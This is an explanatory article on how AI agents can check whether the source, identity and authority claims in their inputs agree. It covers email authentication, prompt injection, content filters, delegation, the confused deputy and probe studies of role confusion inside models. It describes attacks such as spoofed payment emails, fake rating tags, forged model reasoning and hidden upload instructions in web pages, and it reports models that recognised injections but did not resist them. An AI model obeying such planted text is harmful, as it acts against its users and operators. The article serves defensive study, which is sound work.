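# Checking whether source, identity and authority claims agree in AI agent inputs

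## What an agent's inputs say about where they come from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out, by sending an email, running a command or making a payment. The model bases its choices on text from many sources, and much of that text comes with claims about its origin. An email has a sender line, a web page has an address, and a note in the agent's memory may carry the user's name. A consistency check tests whether such claims agree with one another, with the content they accompany, and with a trust anchor, which is a fact about the source that the suspected party could not write, such as an authenticated account number or a valid signature. A conflict signal is the specific mismatch that a check reports. Mail servers ran such checks long before language-model agents existed, but the checks are more pressing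 for agents, which can act on a message, for example by making a payment, before any person has read it.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software first assembles a prompt, which is a list of text items: standing instructions from the provider and the developer, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as opening a file. If the model calls a tool, the software runs the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model answers without calling a tool. When the user sends another message, the software adds it after the entire earlier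 exchange. Once the prompt exceeds a set limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Many agents also keep a memory, which consists of notes that the software saves in one session and inserts into the prompt of a later one.

The model receives a system instruction, a colleague's message, a stranger's web page and last month's note as one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments into which software cuts text. Labels separate the items. Codex gives each item in the initial prompt a role, and the roles rank from system at the top through developer and user to assistant. But a role records where the software put an item, not who wrote it. In Codex, the "user" role covers the words the user types, a description of the working folder that the software generates, and instructions that the software gathers from several other places. The label on tool output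 is even less tied to authorship, because when the agent opens a file, the text comes back as the output of a tool that the developer trusts, whoever wrote the file.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide this mixture into instructions and agent data, and note that nothing enforces a boundary between them. A conventional program keeps its code separate from the data it processes, but a language model has to infer from the text which parts are instructions and which are data. It can therefore mistake a passage written like a user's message for a real one.

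### One email and three questions

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, look up supplier records and prepare bank transfers. An email arrives under the finance director's name, asking for £48,000 to be paid to a regular supplier today, into a new bank account.

A message's provenance is where it came from and which systems it passed through. An identity claim is any statement or label about who produced an input, such as the director's name on the message. Authority is what a source is entitled to instruct, or to state as fact, in the task at hand. People in an office can treat these as one thing without much harm, since hearing the director speak across the desk more or less settles all three. An email separates them because different parties write different parts of it. *Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) identifies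 which party sets each field of a message, and *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) specifies a further field in which the receiving system records what it checked.

| Part of the email | Who supplies it | What the agent can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | The sender | A claim; the sender can type any name |
| From address | The sender | A claim, until the receiving system checks the domain |
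| Reply-To address | The sender | Where answers will go, which may be somewhere else |
| Subject, body, signature block, any statement of approval | The sender | Claims |
| Received lines | Each mail server on the route | The route, as far as the company trusts those servers |
| Return-Path | The receiving server, copying an address from the sending side | A claim inside a line that the system wrote |
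| Authentication-Results | The receiving mail system | The outcome of that system's own checks |

The sender controls nearly everything a human reader would look at in an email. The receiving server writes the Return-Path line, but the sending side supplies the address in it, so even a line the system wrote itself can contain unverified information. A genuine Authentication-Results line contains real findings, but a sender can type one that looks just like it. Kucherawy therefore has the receiving system delete, on arrival, any copy that claims to come from that system, and warns that the presence of the field does not make its contents valid. The same line deserves no trust at all when it appears inside a forwarded message attached to another email.

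By the time the agent gets the email, a tool has usually boiled it down to a short record. The example that Choi and colleagues use has an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. They class the values of the first two as trusted, because the email service generates them, and the last two as untrusted, because the sender writes them. That seems the right place to cut, with a reservation: the sender value is only as good as whatever check the service ran before filling it in, and a record this short has no room for the result of the check. (Attackers can also imitate the service's own fields inside the body.)

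### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who a source is, while authorisation establishes what that source may do. Email has well-developed methods for authentication, which are worth following step by step because they are a working consistency check with clear limits.

Two older methods tie a message to a domain. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the connecting machine against that list. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending system attaches a cryptographic signature that names a domain, and the receiver verifies the signature against a key the domain has published. Neither method checks the From address that the reader sees. A thief can therefore attach a valid signature for a domain the thief owns and put the finance director's address in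 the From line.

The current DMARC standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), closes that gap by requiring the domain in the From line to match a domain that SPF or DKIM has validated. The domain owner can require the two domains to be identical or only to belong to the same organisation. Mail from news.example.com with a valid signature from foo.example.com passes under the looser setting, but with a valid signature from foo.example.net it fails under both. The From domain is the claim, the validated domain is the trust anchor, and a failed check is the conflict signal.

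A pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use. Herr and Levine say that it does not validate the part of the address before the @ sign, so a pass does not distinguish the finance director from an intern at the same company. The standard also does not cover display names, lookalike domains or the content of the message. A thief who registers a near-copy of the company's domain and sets up its records correctly gets a valid pass, because the thief owns that domain.

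The word "authorization" can also mislead. Kucherawy notes that email engineers use it for permission to use a resource or to represent an identity, and counts SPF as an authorization method because it shows that a server may relay mail for a domain. That permission does not extend to spending the company's money, so an agent told that a message is "authorized" in the email sense still has no evidence that the payment is authorized.

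Suppose the finance director did write the email, from the director's own account, and the company's login system confirms it. The agent still doesn't know whether the £48,000 payment is authorised. The company may require a second approver above some sum, or may accept payment orders only through its finance system, in which case the director has no authority to order a transfer by email, even a genuine one. The email also makes a different type of claim, that the supplier's bank details have changed. Although the director can say what the director wants paid, the supplier has to confirm its own bank details, through whatever channel the company uses to verify them.

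Authority also includes the right to state facts, which matters a good deal for agents. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) illustrates this with a restaurant listing in which the merchant writes the tags describing its dishes and the platform publishes the ratings. According to the paper, a tag that states a platform rating exceeds the merchant's authority even if the rating is correct.

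What an agent needs to know about a message's source also depends on the action requested. An agent can do useful work with an invoice or a question about opening hours without being able to identify the sender, since anyone may send one.

### Prompt injection and content filters

Prompt injection is an attack in which text the agent reads makes it act against the wishes of its user or operator. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model through the content of the conversation. Early attacks were often bare commands planted in a web page. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that effective attacks have come to resemble the social engineering used on people. It gives an example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, of a businesslike email about a company restructuring.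 The body of the email falsely stated that the recipient's assistant was already authorised to handle employee records and submit details from them to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI called prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Developers have mostly responded with defences that work on the text. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts content scanning, which looks for signs of an attack in a passage's content, with provenance tracking, which labels a passage by where it came from and bars untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions. A content filter, in the strict sense, uses only the first method, so it judges an input by its text and ignores its source.

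The most common filter is a trained classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined four such products and found that the three with public designs are built the same way. The developer fine-tunes a small language model on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks, then places it before or after the agent. When the classifier flags a text as unsafe, the system withholds the text and returns a stock refusal. Other developers use a second model to edit the text. Kariyappa and colleagues describe PromptArmor, which prompts a general-purpose language model to find and remove injected passages, and DataFilter, which uses a model trained specifically to remove malicious instructions and keep the rest.

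Spotlighting works differently from these, though people often group them together. It puts markings around untrusted text to show the agent's own model where the text came from, but this source information is coarse. A marking around a whole email doesn't distinguish the sender line, which the service filled in, from the body, which a stranger wrote, and how the text is handled still depends on the model.

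All of these have something to detect when an attack looks like an attack, but they have trouble with claims that look like ordinary data. Suppose the accounts mailbox receives two identically worded emails, one from the director and one from a thief, asking for payment into the supplier's new account. A filter that judges only the words must return the same verdict on both, so it either lets the theft through or blocks the director. Better training cannot help with this pair, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two messages. Real forgeries seldom match an honest message word for word, and a filter will catch clumsy ones, but the attacker chooses the words and can keep making them look more ordinary.

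*PIPES* describes a user who asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant is rated 3.9 and its rival 4.5. When the attacker plants a command in the listing's tags, a second model that reviews the agent's orders blocks the purchase. When the attacker instead uses the tags to claim a rating of 4.9, the reviewer approves the purchase, because it matches the user's request and the tags contain no command to find. OpenAI describes the general difficulty in similar terms: for an input filter, spotting a fully developed attack becomes the same problem as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Giving the filter the authenticated sender and the supplier's record would supply that context, but would also turn it from a content filter into a consistency check.

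Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks on the classifiers were not obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of benign text. They still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attempts with little overhead.

### How trials measure a defence

Researchers report two numbers for a defence. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defence switched on. Judging a defence requires both, because a filter that blocks every email has an attack success rate of zero but also a benign utility close to zero.

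Definitions of an attempt vary, and the choice greatly changes the attack success rate. Kariyappa and colleagues give the attacker up to ten tries at each case and count the case as a success if any of them works. If each try had an independent 10% chance, the rate over ten tries would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so either 10% or 65% could be an accurate figure for the same defence. Measures of utility also vary. In the same trials, one benchmark gives partial credit for the requirements a task meets, while the other scores each task as done or not done.

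The larger question is whether the test lets the attacker respond to the defence. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, whereas in an adaptive attack the attacker keeps revising its approach to get past the particular defence it faces. In the *PIPES* trials, for instance, the attacker is a language model that receives the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdict after each failure, before it tries again.

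Adaptive testing became hard to avoid after October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Against Spotlighting, the attack success rate rose from about 1% on a fixed set of attacks to above 95%.

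The group tested each defence on the benchmarks its designers had used, and cautions against ranking the defences by the resulting rates. The same caution applies whenever two trials differ in their tasks, the number of tries or what the attacker can see.

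## How conflicts between source, identity and authority are defined

Two claims conflict when they cannot both be true. Most conflicts between claims on a message appear only when another fact or rule connects them. Suppose the invoice email carries the finance director's name, and the company's mail system attaches the number of the account that sent it. The name and number conflict only because the staff directory lists that account under a warehouse temp and company rules allow one user per account.

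A definition of conflict needs three parts: the claims attached to an input (C), the trust anchors (T), and the rules that connect them (R), such as who owns which account and who may supply which value. The input is in conflict when the statements in C, T and R cannot all be true together. The most useful conflict signal is the smallest group of statements that cannot all be true, because a person or program can then investigate only those.

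It matters whether one of the conflicting claims comes from a trust anchor. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a database that records who asserted each statement. It uses "disagreement" for two sets of statements that cannot both be true, and "delusion" for a set that contradicts what the database treats as fact. A disagreement shows that at least one set is wrong, but not which. If one email gives the supplier's old bank account and another gives a new one, the agent knows only that it should ask. If the company's supplier record also lists the old account, the second email becomes suspect, although the record may be out of date. The database keeps a contradicted statement as a belief instead of deleting it. This would suit an agent too, because whoever investigates will want to know what the email claimed.

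A source is not in conflict with anything just because nobody has vouched for it. Kariyappa and colleagues give their checker the same rule.

### The main signals

The table lists six mismatches that a check can report. Each has honest causes as well as dishonest ones.

| Signal | Example | An honest way it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Display name against account number | The name is the finance director's, but the authenticated account belongs to a warehouse temp | The temp is covering for the director's assistant |
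| Stated identity against stored record | An outside agent introduces itself as the supplier's billing agent, but the registry lists its identifier under another company | The supplier has just hired that company to do its billing |
| Content against the role of its source | A courier's delivery notice contains an order to release a payment | The parcel really does carry a customs fee |
| Request against the permissions of its author | A sales assistant asks for every employee's salary | The assistant moved to payroll yesterday |
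| Value against the source allowed to supply it | A recipe website selects which of the user's payment cards to charge | The user chose that card on the site earlier |
| Missing or invalid signature | A supplier that signs all its invoices sends one without a signature, or with one that fails to verify | A mailing list changed the message after the supplier signed it |

Checking whether a name matches an account takes little more than a staff directory. Checking authority requires a list of what each source may ask for and which sources may supply each value, and many companies have never written one.

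The payment-card example comes from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026). A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page names a card to use. The purchase serves the user's task and requires a card, so the action itself looks normal. But only the user should choose the card, even though the same page may properly set the oven temperature.

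Their formal definition has trouble with this case. It requires every action to serve the user's task, which they write as Hₐ = 1. It then adds a condition on each source *s* behind the action:

*s* is authenticated, or Hₐ = 1

The second half is meant to let an agent follow a stranger's recipe. But because the definition already requires Hₐ = 1, this condition can never reject anything by itself. The card purchase therefore passes, although the paper classes it as a violation. Attaching a rule to each value would fix this by allowing the recipe's author to set the temperature but only the user to set the card.

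### Email alignment, step by step

Email authentication is a widely deployed check that uses the From domain, the domain that SPF or DKIM validated, and a DMARC rule that connects the two.

The IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, published the current DMARC standard in May 2026. The standard includes an example of a message that passes SPF but fails to align. An email has two sender addresses, the envelope address and the From address. The sending server announces the envelope address when it connects, and readers seldom see it. In the example, the envelope address is sender@example.net and the From address is sender@child.example.com. The receiving server proceeds as follows, with details added where the example leaves them out.

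1. It takes the domain from the From line, child.example.com.
2. It looks for a published DMARC policy covering that domain. Suppose it finds one at example.com.
3. It runs SPF on the envelope domain, example.net. The connecting server is on example.net's list, so SPF passes.
4. It looks for DKIM signatures. Suppose there are none.
5. It compares example.net with child.example.com. The two are not identical and do not belong to the same organisation, so they do not align.
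6. With no aligned domain, the message fails DMARC.

The SPF result is correct because the server is allowed to send mail for example.net, but it doesn't verify the name the reader sees.

Besides pass and fail, the standard has a result of "none", for a domain that has published no policy, and two error results for checks that could not finish. An agent that treats these results as failures will mark messages from every small supplier without a policy as forged, while one that treats them as passes will accept messages whenever a lookup fails. A missing signature counts as a conflict only if a rule requires one. For email, that rule is the domain owner's published policy.

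Besides lookalike domains, alignment misses compromised accounts. If a thief breaks into the director's real mailbox, the thief's mail passes because the company's own servers send and sign it. Under DMARC's looser setting, somebody who controls the records of one subdomain can also get a pass for an address at the parent domain. The strict setting prevents this, but according to Herr and Levine nearly all domain owners have found the looser one sufficient. They also warn that many owners have published extremely broad SPF lists, so mail from a server the owner never meant to trust may pass.

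### Why agreement among the sender's own fields proves almost nothing

The display name, From address, job title and signature block on the invoice email may all agree with one another. A likelihood ratio measures how much that should reassure the agent:

P(agreement if genuine) / P(agreement if spoofed)

Multiplying the odds that the message was genuine before the check by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

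Suppose, for illustration, that these fields agree in 98% of genuine messages and 97% of spoofed ones. Some genuine messages disagree because honest people mistype addresses and forget to update their job titles. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.97, or about 1.01. If the agent began at even odds, agreement raises its confidence that the message is genuine from 50% to 50.3%. A thief may well fill in the fields more carefully than the real director, in which case the ratio drops below 1 and agreement counts slightly against the message.

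Extra fields of the same kind don't help, because whoever copied the name can also copy the job title and telephone number. Once one field matches, the others would match anyway. If a checker treated five matching fields as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, it would multiply the odds by 32 when the evidence justified multiplying them by only 1.01.

The message also carries an account number, which the mail system attaches and the sender cannot edit. In this example, the number matches the director's account in 95% of genuine messages, while a thief produces a match 1% of the time by getting into that account.

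| What the agent observes | Ratio, genuine to spoofed | Chance the message is genuine, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's own fields agree | 0.98 / 0.97 ≈ 1.01 | 50.3% |
| They agree, and the account number matches | 1.01 × (0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 96 | 99% |
| They agree, but the account number does not match | 1.01 × (0.05 / 0.99) ≈ 0.05 | 5% |

The multiplication assumes that, among genuine messages and among spoofed ones, whether the account matches is independent of whether the other fields agree. Even odds keep the arithmetic simple, but in a real mailbox the starting odds depend on how common attacks are and can change the final figure a great deal. A thief who keeps trying also has a better chance of success. If he sends a hundred messages, each with an independent 1% chance of a match, he has a 63% chance of at least one match.

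*Beyond fabrication* (2026) gives an example of a ratio near 1. It tests whether numbers in papers written by AI research agents come from the sources they should. The simplest check accepts a number if it finds a matching value. On a held-out sample of 60 claims, this check accepted essentially all of the traceable claims and 87% of the rest, a ratio of about 1.15. Of the claims it accepted, 69% were traceable, roughly the same share as in the whole sample. The sample is small, but the check did even worse on the development data, where it accepted 95% of the untraceable claims. Precision became high once the checker also scored where each value came from.

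### Impersonation and delegation

When the message comes from another software agent, the trust anchor is often a cryptographic key. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, define impersonation for this setting. Each agent derives an identifier from its public key, and a registry maps each identifier to exactly one agent. An agent proves that it controls an identifier by signing a challenge with the matching private key. In slightly simplified notation, agent *a*, presenting identifier *v* with signature *σ*, is an impersonator when

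checkProof(*v*, *σ*) = true and owner(*v*) ≠ *a*

That is, the signature is valid for the identifier, but the identifier belongs to somebody else.

This definition covers only an agent that has obtained another's key. It leaves out the simpler trick of signing with one's own key while claiming to be somebody else, which the paper deals with in a worked example. A rival trading bot, AgentY, signs correctly with its own identifier but tells a trading partner that it is AgentX. The partner looks up the identifier in a stored record, finds that it belongs to AgentY, and rejects the claim. A stolen key is much harder to detect because the verifier sees only the identifier and the signature, both of which point to the victim, so it cannot test whether owner(*v*) ≠ *a*. The paper's proof that impersonation almost never succeeds assumes that the attacker does not have the victim's key.

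Knowing which agent sent a request leaves open whether the agent may make it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) divides the matter into identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation, which limits the authority passed along. Ramil and colleagues define authorisation under delegation for a person *u*, an agent *a*, a permission *p* and a time *t*. Authorised(*u*, *a*, *p*, *t*) is true exactly when all of these hold:

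- *u* is the registered owner of *a*;
- *u* has delegated *p* to *a* for a period running from some start time to some end time;
- *t* falls within that period;
- *u* has not revoked the delegation by time *t*.

In one example, Alice lets her trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 for thirty days. A trade on day 31 fails only because the permission has expired; the agent's identity and Alice's ownership are still valid. It helps if the check reports which condition failed, because an expired permission usually needs to be renewed, while one that was never granted needs to be investigated.

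However, none of the definition's four conditions tests whether *u* had the permission *u* delegated. A junior clerk who has no right to approve £48,000 payments could delegate that right to an agent, and the formula would return true unless some other control stopped the clerk from registering the delegation. A sound check has to trace the authority back to someone who holds it.

Tracing an agent's authority back to whoever granted it can be complicated when several people share the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that treats delegations as links in a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path remains valid. If two managers have each given the agent access to supplier records and one withdraws it, the agent's next request for those records is still authorized.

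Many agents act under the user's own login, for instance in the user's browser. This makes these checks difficult, because a service such as a bank can't tell the agent from the user and so has nothing to compare. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) call this impersonation too, using the word more broadly to include agents the user has authorized. They recommend access tokens that identify both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. A service can then check the agent's own identity and the authority it inherits at the time of the request, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires for every action.

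A valid credential only partly identifies an agent. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that hundreds of copies of an agent can run at once with the same credential, and that a valid credential cannot prove the agent is carrying out the intentions of the person it represents.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example of genuine identity combined with misused authority. Hardy calls it a nearly true story, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had its licence and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote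 the billing records.

Nobody in Hardy's story impersonated anyone. He traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it. The compiler should have used its licence for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to apply.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the idea into four conditions on a user U, a deputy D and a privilege, such as writing to a particular file:

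1. U does not have the privilege.
2. D has it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises the privilege.

The billing file and the statistics file both meet all four conditions, even though the company intended the compiler to write to the statistics file. The user could not write to that file, the compiler could, and the user's request to run the compiler caused it to do so. People use deputies largely to do things they can't do themselves, and an accounts agent that pays an approved invoice for an employee with no access to the bank would also meet the definition. A usable check therefore has to include Hardy's point and determine whose authority a given action should draw on.

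Siu and colleagues adapt the idea to language-model agents. In their example, an authenticated employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has permission to read the personnel database but the employee does not, and the agent should apply the employee's permissions instead of its own. The conflict signal is a request that exceeds the requester's permissions, and the check can find it only by looking up the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

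The invoice agent can go wrong in a similar way without any insider, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. The agent reads a message requesting a payment and passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't mention that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It has authenticated its caller correctly, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the request.

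Detecting this from the outside requires knowing which text caused the action. That was easy in Hardy's case because the user had typed the name of the file. It is harder with a language model, which draws on everything in its prompt at once. Siu and colleagues define an "instruction attribution function" that identifies the inputs behind each action, but they present it as an ideal that real defences can only approximate.

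Hardy's remedy avoids the detection problem. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not hand over a capability for it. Similarly, an agent that receives only a capability to read the mailbox cannot make a payment, whatever the emails contain. This restriction is harder to arrange for an agent that must both read invoices and pay them.

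### Consistent falsehoods and honest conflicts

A message can pass the check and still be false. If the finance director writes from the right account, with the right permissions, and lies about why the company owes the money, comparing source, identity and authority will not reveal the lie. Signatures have the same limit. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit in images that carry a signed record of origin under the C2PA industry standard. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record since a particular key signed it, but not that the record is true or complete.

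The researchers generated 500 images with an AI model and embedded an invisible watermark identifying them as synthetic. They then signed versions with a record that described only editing in a photo program and omitted the AI origin. The signature was valid and the watermark was detectable, so each check passed on its own. A joint check compared the two and classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including versions compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot.

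The researchers got that perfect score on images they made themselves, with a watermark they knew to look for. If an attacker removed the watermark, the image would have a valid record and no watermark, just like a genuine photograph. The two signals also don't strictly contradict each other, because someone may well have edited an AI-generated picture in a photo program. They conflict only under a rule that the record must disclose AI origin, and C2PA has no such rule. The checker has to add it, and will then flag honest editors who left out the disclosure as well as people trying to deceive.

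Email forwarding produces conflicts even when no one is being dishonest. In an example from Herr and Levine, a bank writes to a customer's alumni address, and the university relays the message to the customer's real mailbox. The message arrives from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list of approved servers, so SPF will most likely fail. A DKIM signature usually survives simple relaying. Mailing lists cause more trouble, and receiving systems frequently reject mail that lists pass on with the original From line. List software has adapted by rewriting that line, often replacing the author's address with the list's own. The message then passes, but its From line no longer identifies the person who wrote it.

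Shared accounts make a sender's identity harder to check. If two bookkeepers use one login, the account number shows only that one of them sent the message. A check that expects a single owner will report a conflict whenever the other bookkeeper signs a message. Allowing either name removes these false alarms but also lets each bookkeeper pose as the other.

A stale record can make a legitimate request look like a conflict and an outdated claim look consistent. When a company replaces its finance director and updates the directory three days later, the new director's first requests conflict with the record, while messages from the old director's account still agree with it. Faster updates shorten this period but do not remove it. In the trading example of Ramil and colleagues, Alice revokes her agent's permission while a $50,000 trade is waiting to go through. The ledger that stores permissions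 adds a block every 12 seconds, and a change becomes final after about 20 blocks, or four minutes. The design therefore holds large trades for 64 blocks, about 13 minutes. If Alice submits the revocation 5 blocks into the hold, it becomes final at block 25 and stops the trade. If she submits it at block 50, it becomes final at block 70, six blocks after the hold ends.

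## Measurements inside models: do they track who is speaking?

The checks described so far run in ordinary software, such as mail servers and registries. Leaving the checking to the model would be simpler, since it already reads the message and its labels together, but that could work only if the model keeps track of where each passage came from. Researchers can partly test whether it does by examining the numbers inside a model as it reads.

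### Role labels and the instruction hierarchy

Chat software labels each role in a prompt with reserved tokens that outside writers are not supposed to be able to produce. These labels have little effect unless the model is trained to act on them. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models often gave a developer's instructions no more priority than a stranger's text. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output such as web pages.

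"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source, using two kinds of example. In examples with compatible instructions, the parts of a request (write a poem, use Spanish, keep to 20 lines) appeared at different levels of the ranking, and the model was trained to answer as it would have answered the whole request. In examples with conflicting instructions, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The training data treated every instruction found on a web page as one to ignore. The trained model resisted kinds of attack absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

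OpenAI has since added a developer level below system. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rule as a procedure. The procedure starts with every possible response and works down through the system, developer, user and tool levels. At each level, it keeps only the responses that also satisfy that level's instructions. If none would remain, it skips the level.

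Suppose the invoice agent's system message forbids payments to any account missing from the supplier record. The emailed request to pay a new account conflicts with that rule, so the procedure drops it. Without that rule, the procedure would keep the request because it conflicts with nothing. The hierarchy settles conflicts between channels, but it provides no check on whether the sender had any authority.

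Further training on the hierarchy raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. These scores measure behaviour, and a model could achieve them in two ways. It might detect that a passage came from a web page and treat it as data, or it might detect a familiar type of attack. Only the first would help much against an unfamiliar attack.

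### How a role probe works

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to tell these apart by looking inside the model. As a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that reflects the token and the text before it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers. For an activation list *h*, it computes the probability of each role *r* as

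P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

where training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b* for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. If the probe predicts the role well, the activations contain information about it in an easily readable form.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. (The reasoning label marks the working notes that many models write before answering.) Because the words were identical under all five labels, the probe could learn only the difference that the label made. Training on real conversations would not work, because text with a user label also sounds like a user, and the probe could learn the style instead.

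The researchers then ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on a short conversation about growing tomatoes and applied the probe. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning, while the user's text scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. When they removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probe had learned only from labels. When they wrapped the entire conversation in a user label, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

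Those three figures come from a single conversation. A larger test, with 200 conversations and four open-weight models, put users' messages inside a tool label. An agent faces this situation when a web page contains text written like a user's request.

| Model | User score, correct label | User score, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
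| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the label alone determined the score, the middle column would be close to zero and the last close to 100%. Position in the prompt can also outweigh the label. On gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the prompt scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

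### From probe scores to behaviour

To test whether the scores mattered for model behavior, Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests. They wrote it to look like the model's own notes, with the conclusion that the request was allowed. Across 313 requests and six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% without the forgery.

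The researchers then had another model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the rewriting also reduced the forged text's average reasoning score from 79% to 29%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded about as often (60%) as those with plausible ones (63%).

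A second experiment is closer to the invoice case. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of simulated passwords. Ye and colleagues kept the instruction the same and changed only the text around it, using 212 templates that attributed the instruction to the user, to another source, or to nobody. In 1,000 trials grouped by the instruction's user score, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

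Stating that the text came from the user was often enough to raise its user score. Templates that attributed the instruction to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% ranked by user score. An unsupported identity claim in a web page had much the same effect on the activations as a real label.

Such templates may be better attacks for reasons unrelated to the probe, so the researchers fitted a regression that included both the user score and the template's claimed role. The coefficient on the user score was 6.01, so among templates claiming the same role, a score ten percentage points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of success (e^0.601).

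### How much the probes establish

A probe shows what someone can read out of a model, which may not be what the model uses. The rewriting experiment is stronger causal evidence because the researchers changed the style, kept the argument and saw the attacks fail. However, rewriting changes the words, which changes a great deal inside the model. The experiment therefore shows that style affects compliance, but not whether it does so through the activations the probe reads. The link between user scores and success in the agent trials is a correlation, from one model, ten web pages and one harmful instruction.

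The probe's scores also have to add up to 100% across the roles it was trained on. A high reasoning score therefore means that style outweighed the label in the features the probe had learned, but the label may still have had an effect. In the four-model test, the tool label lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trained a different probe to separate instructions from data, using prompts designed so that individual words would not give the answer away. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary architecture, the probe could separate them reliably after several layers. Given this result, Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries "dissolve in latent space", meaning in the activations, seems too strong. A model may well represent the distinction somewhere and still act on the style. Such probes also need careful interpretation,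 because Leong could not separate provenance from formatting with one, and some probes for injected text have learned shortcuts such as its length.

Even when a model notices an attack, it may not resist it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns where the prompt contained an injection and a probe detected it, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Better source tracking alone would not fix those cases.

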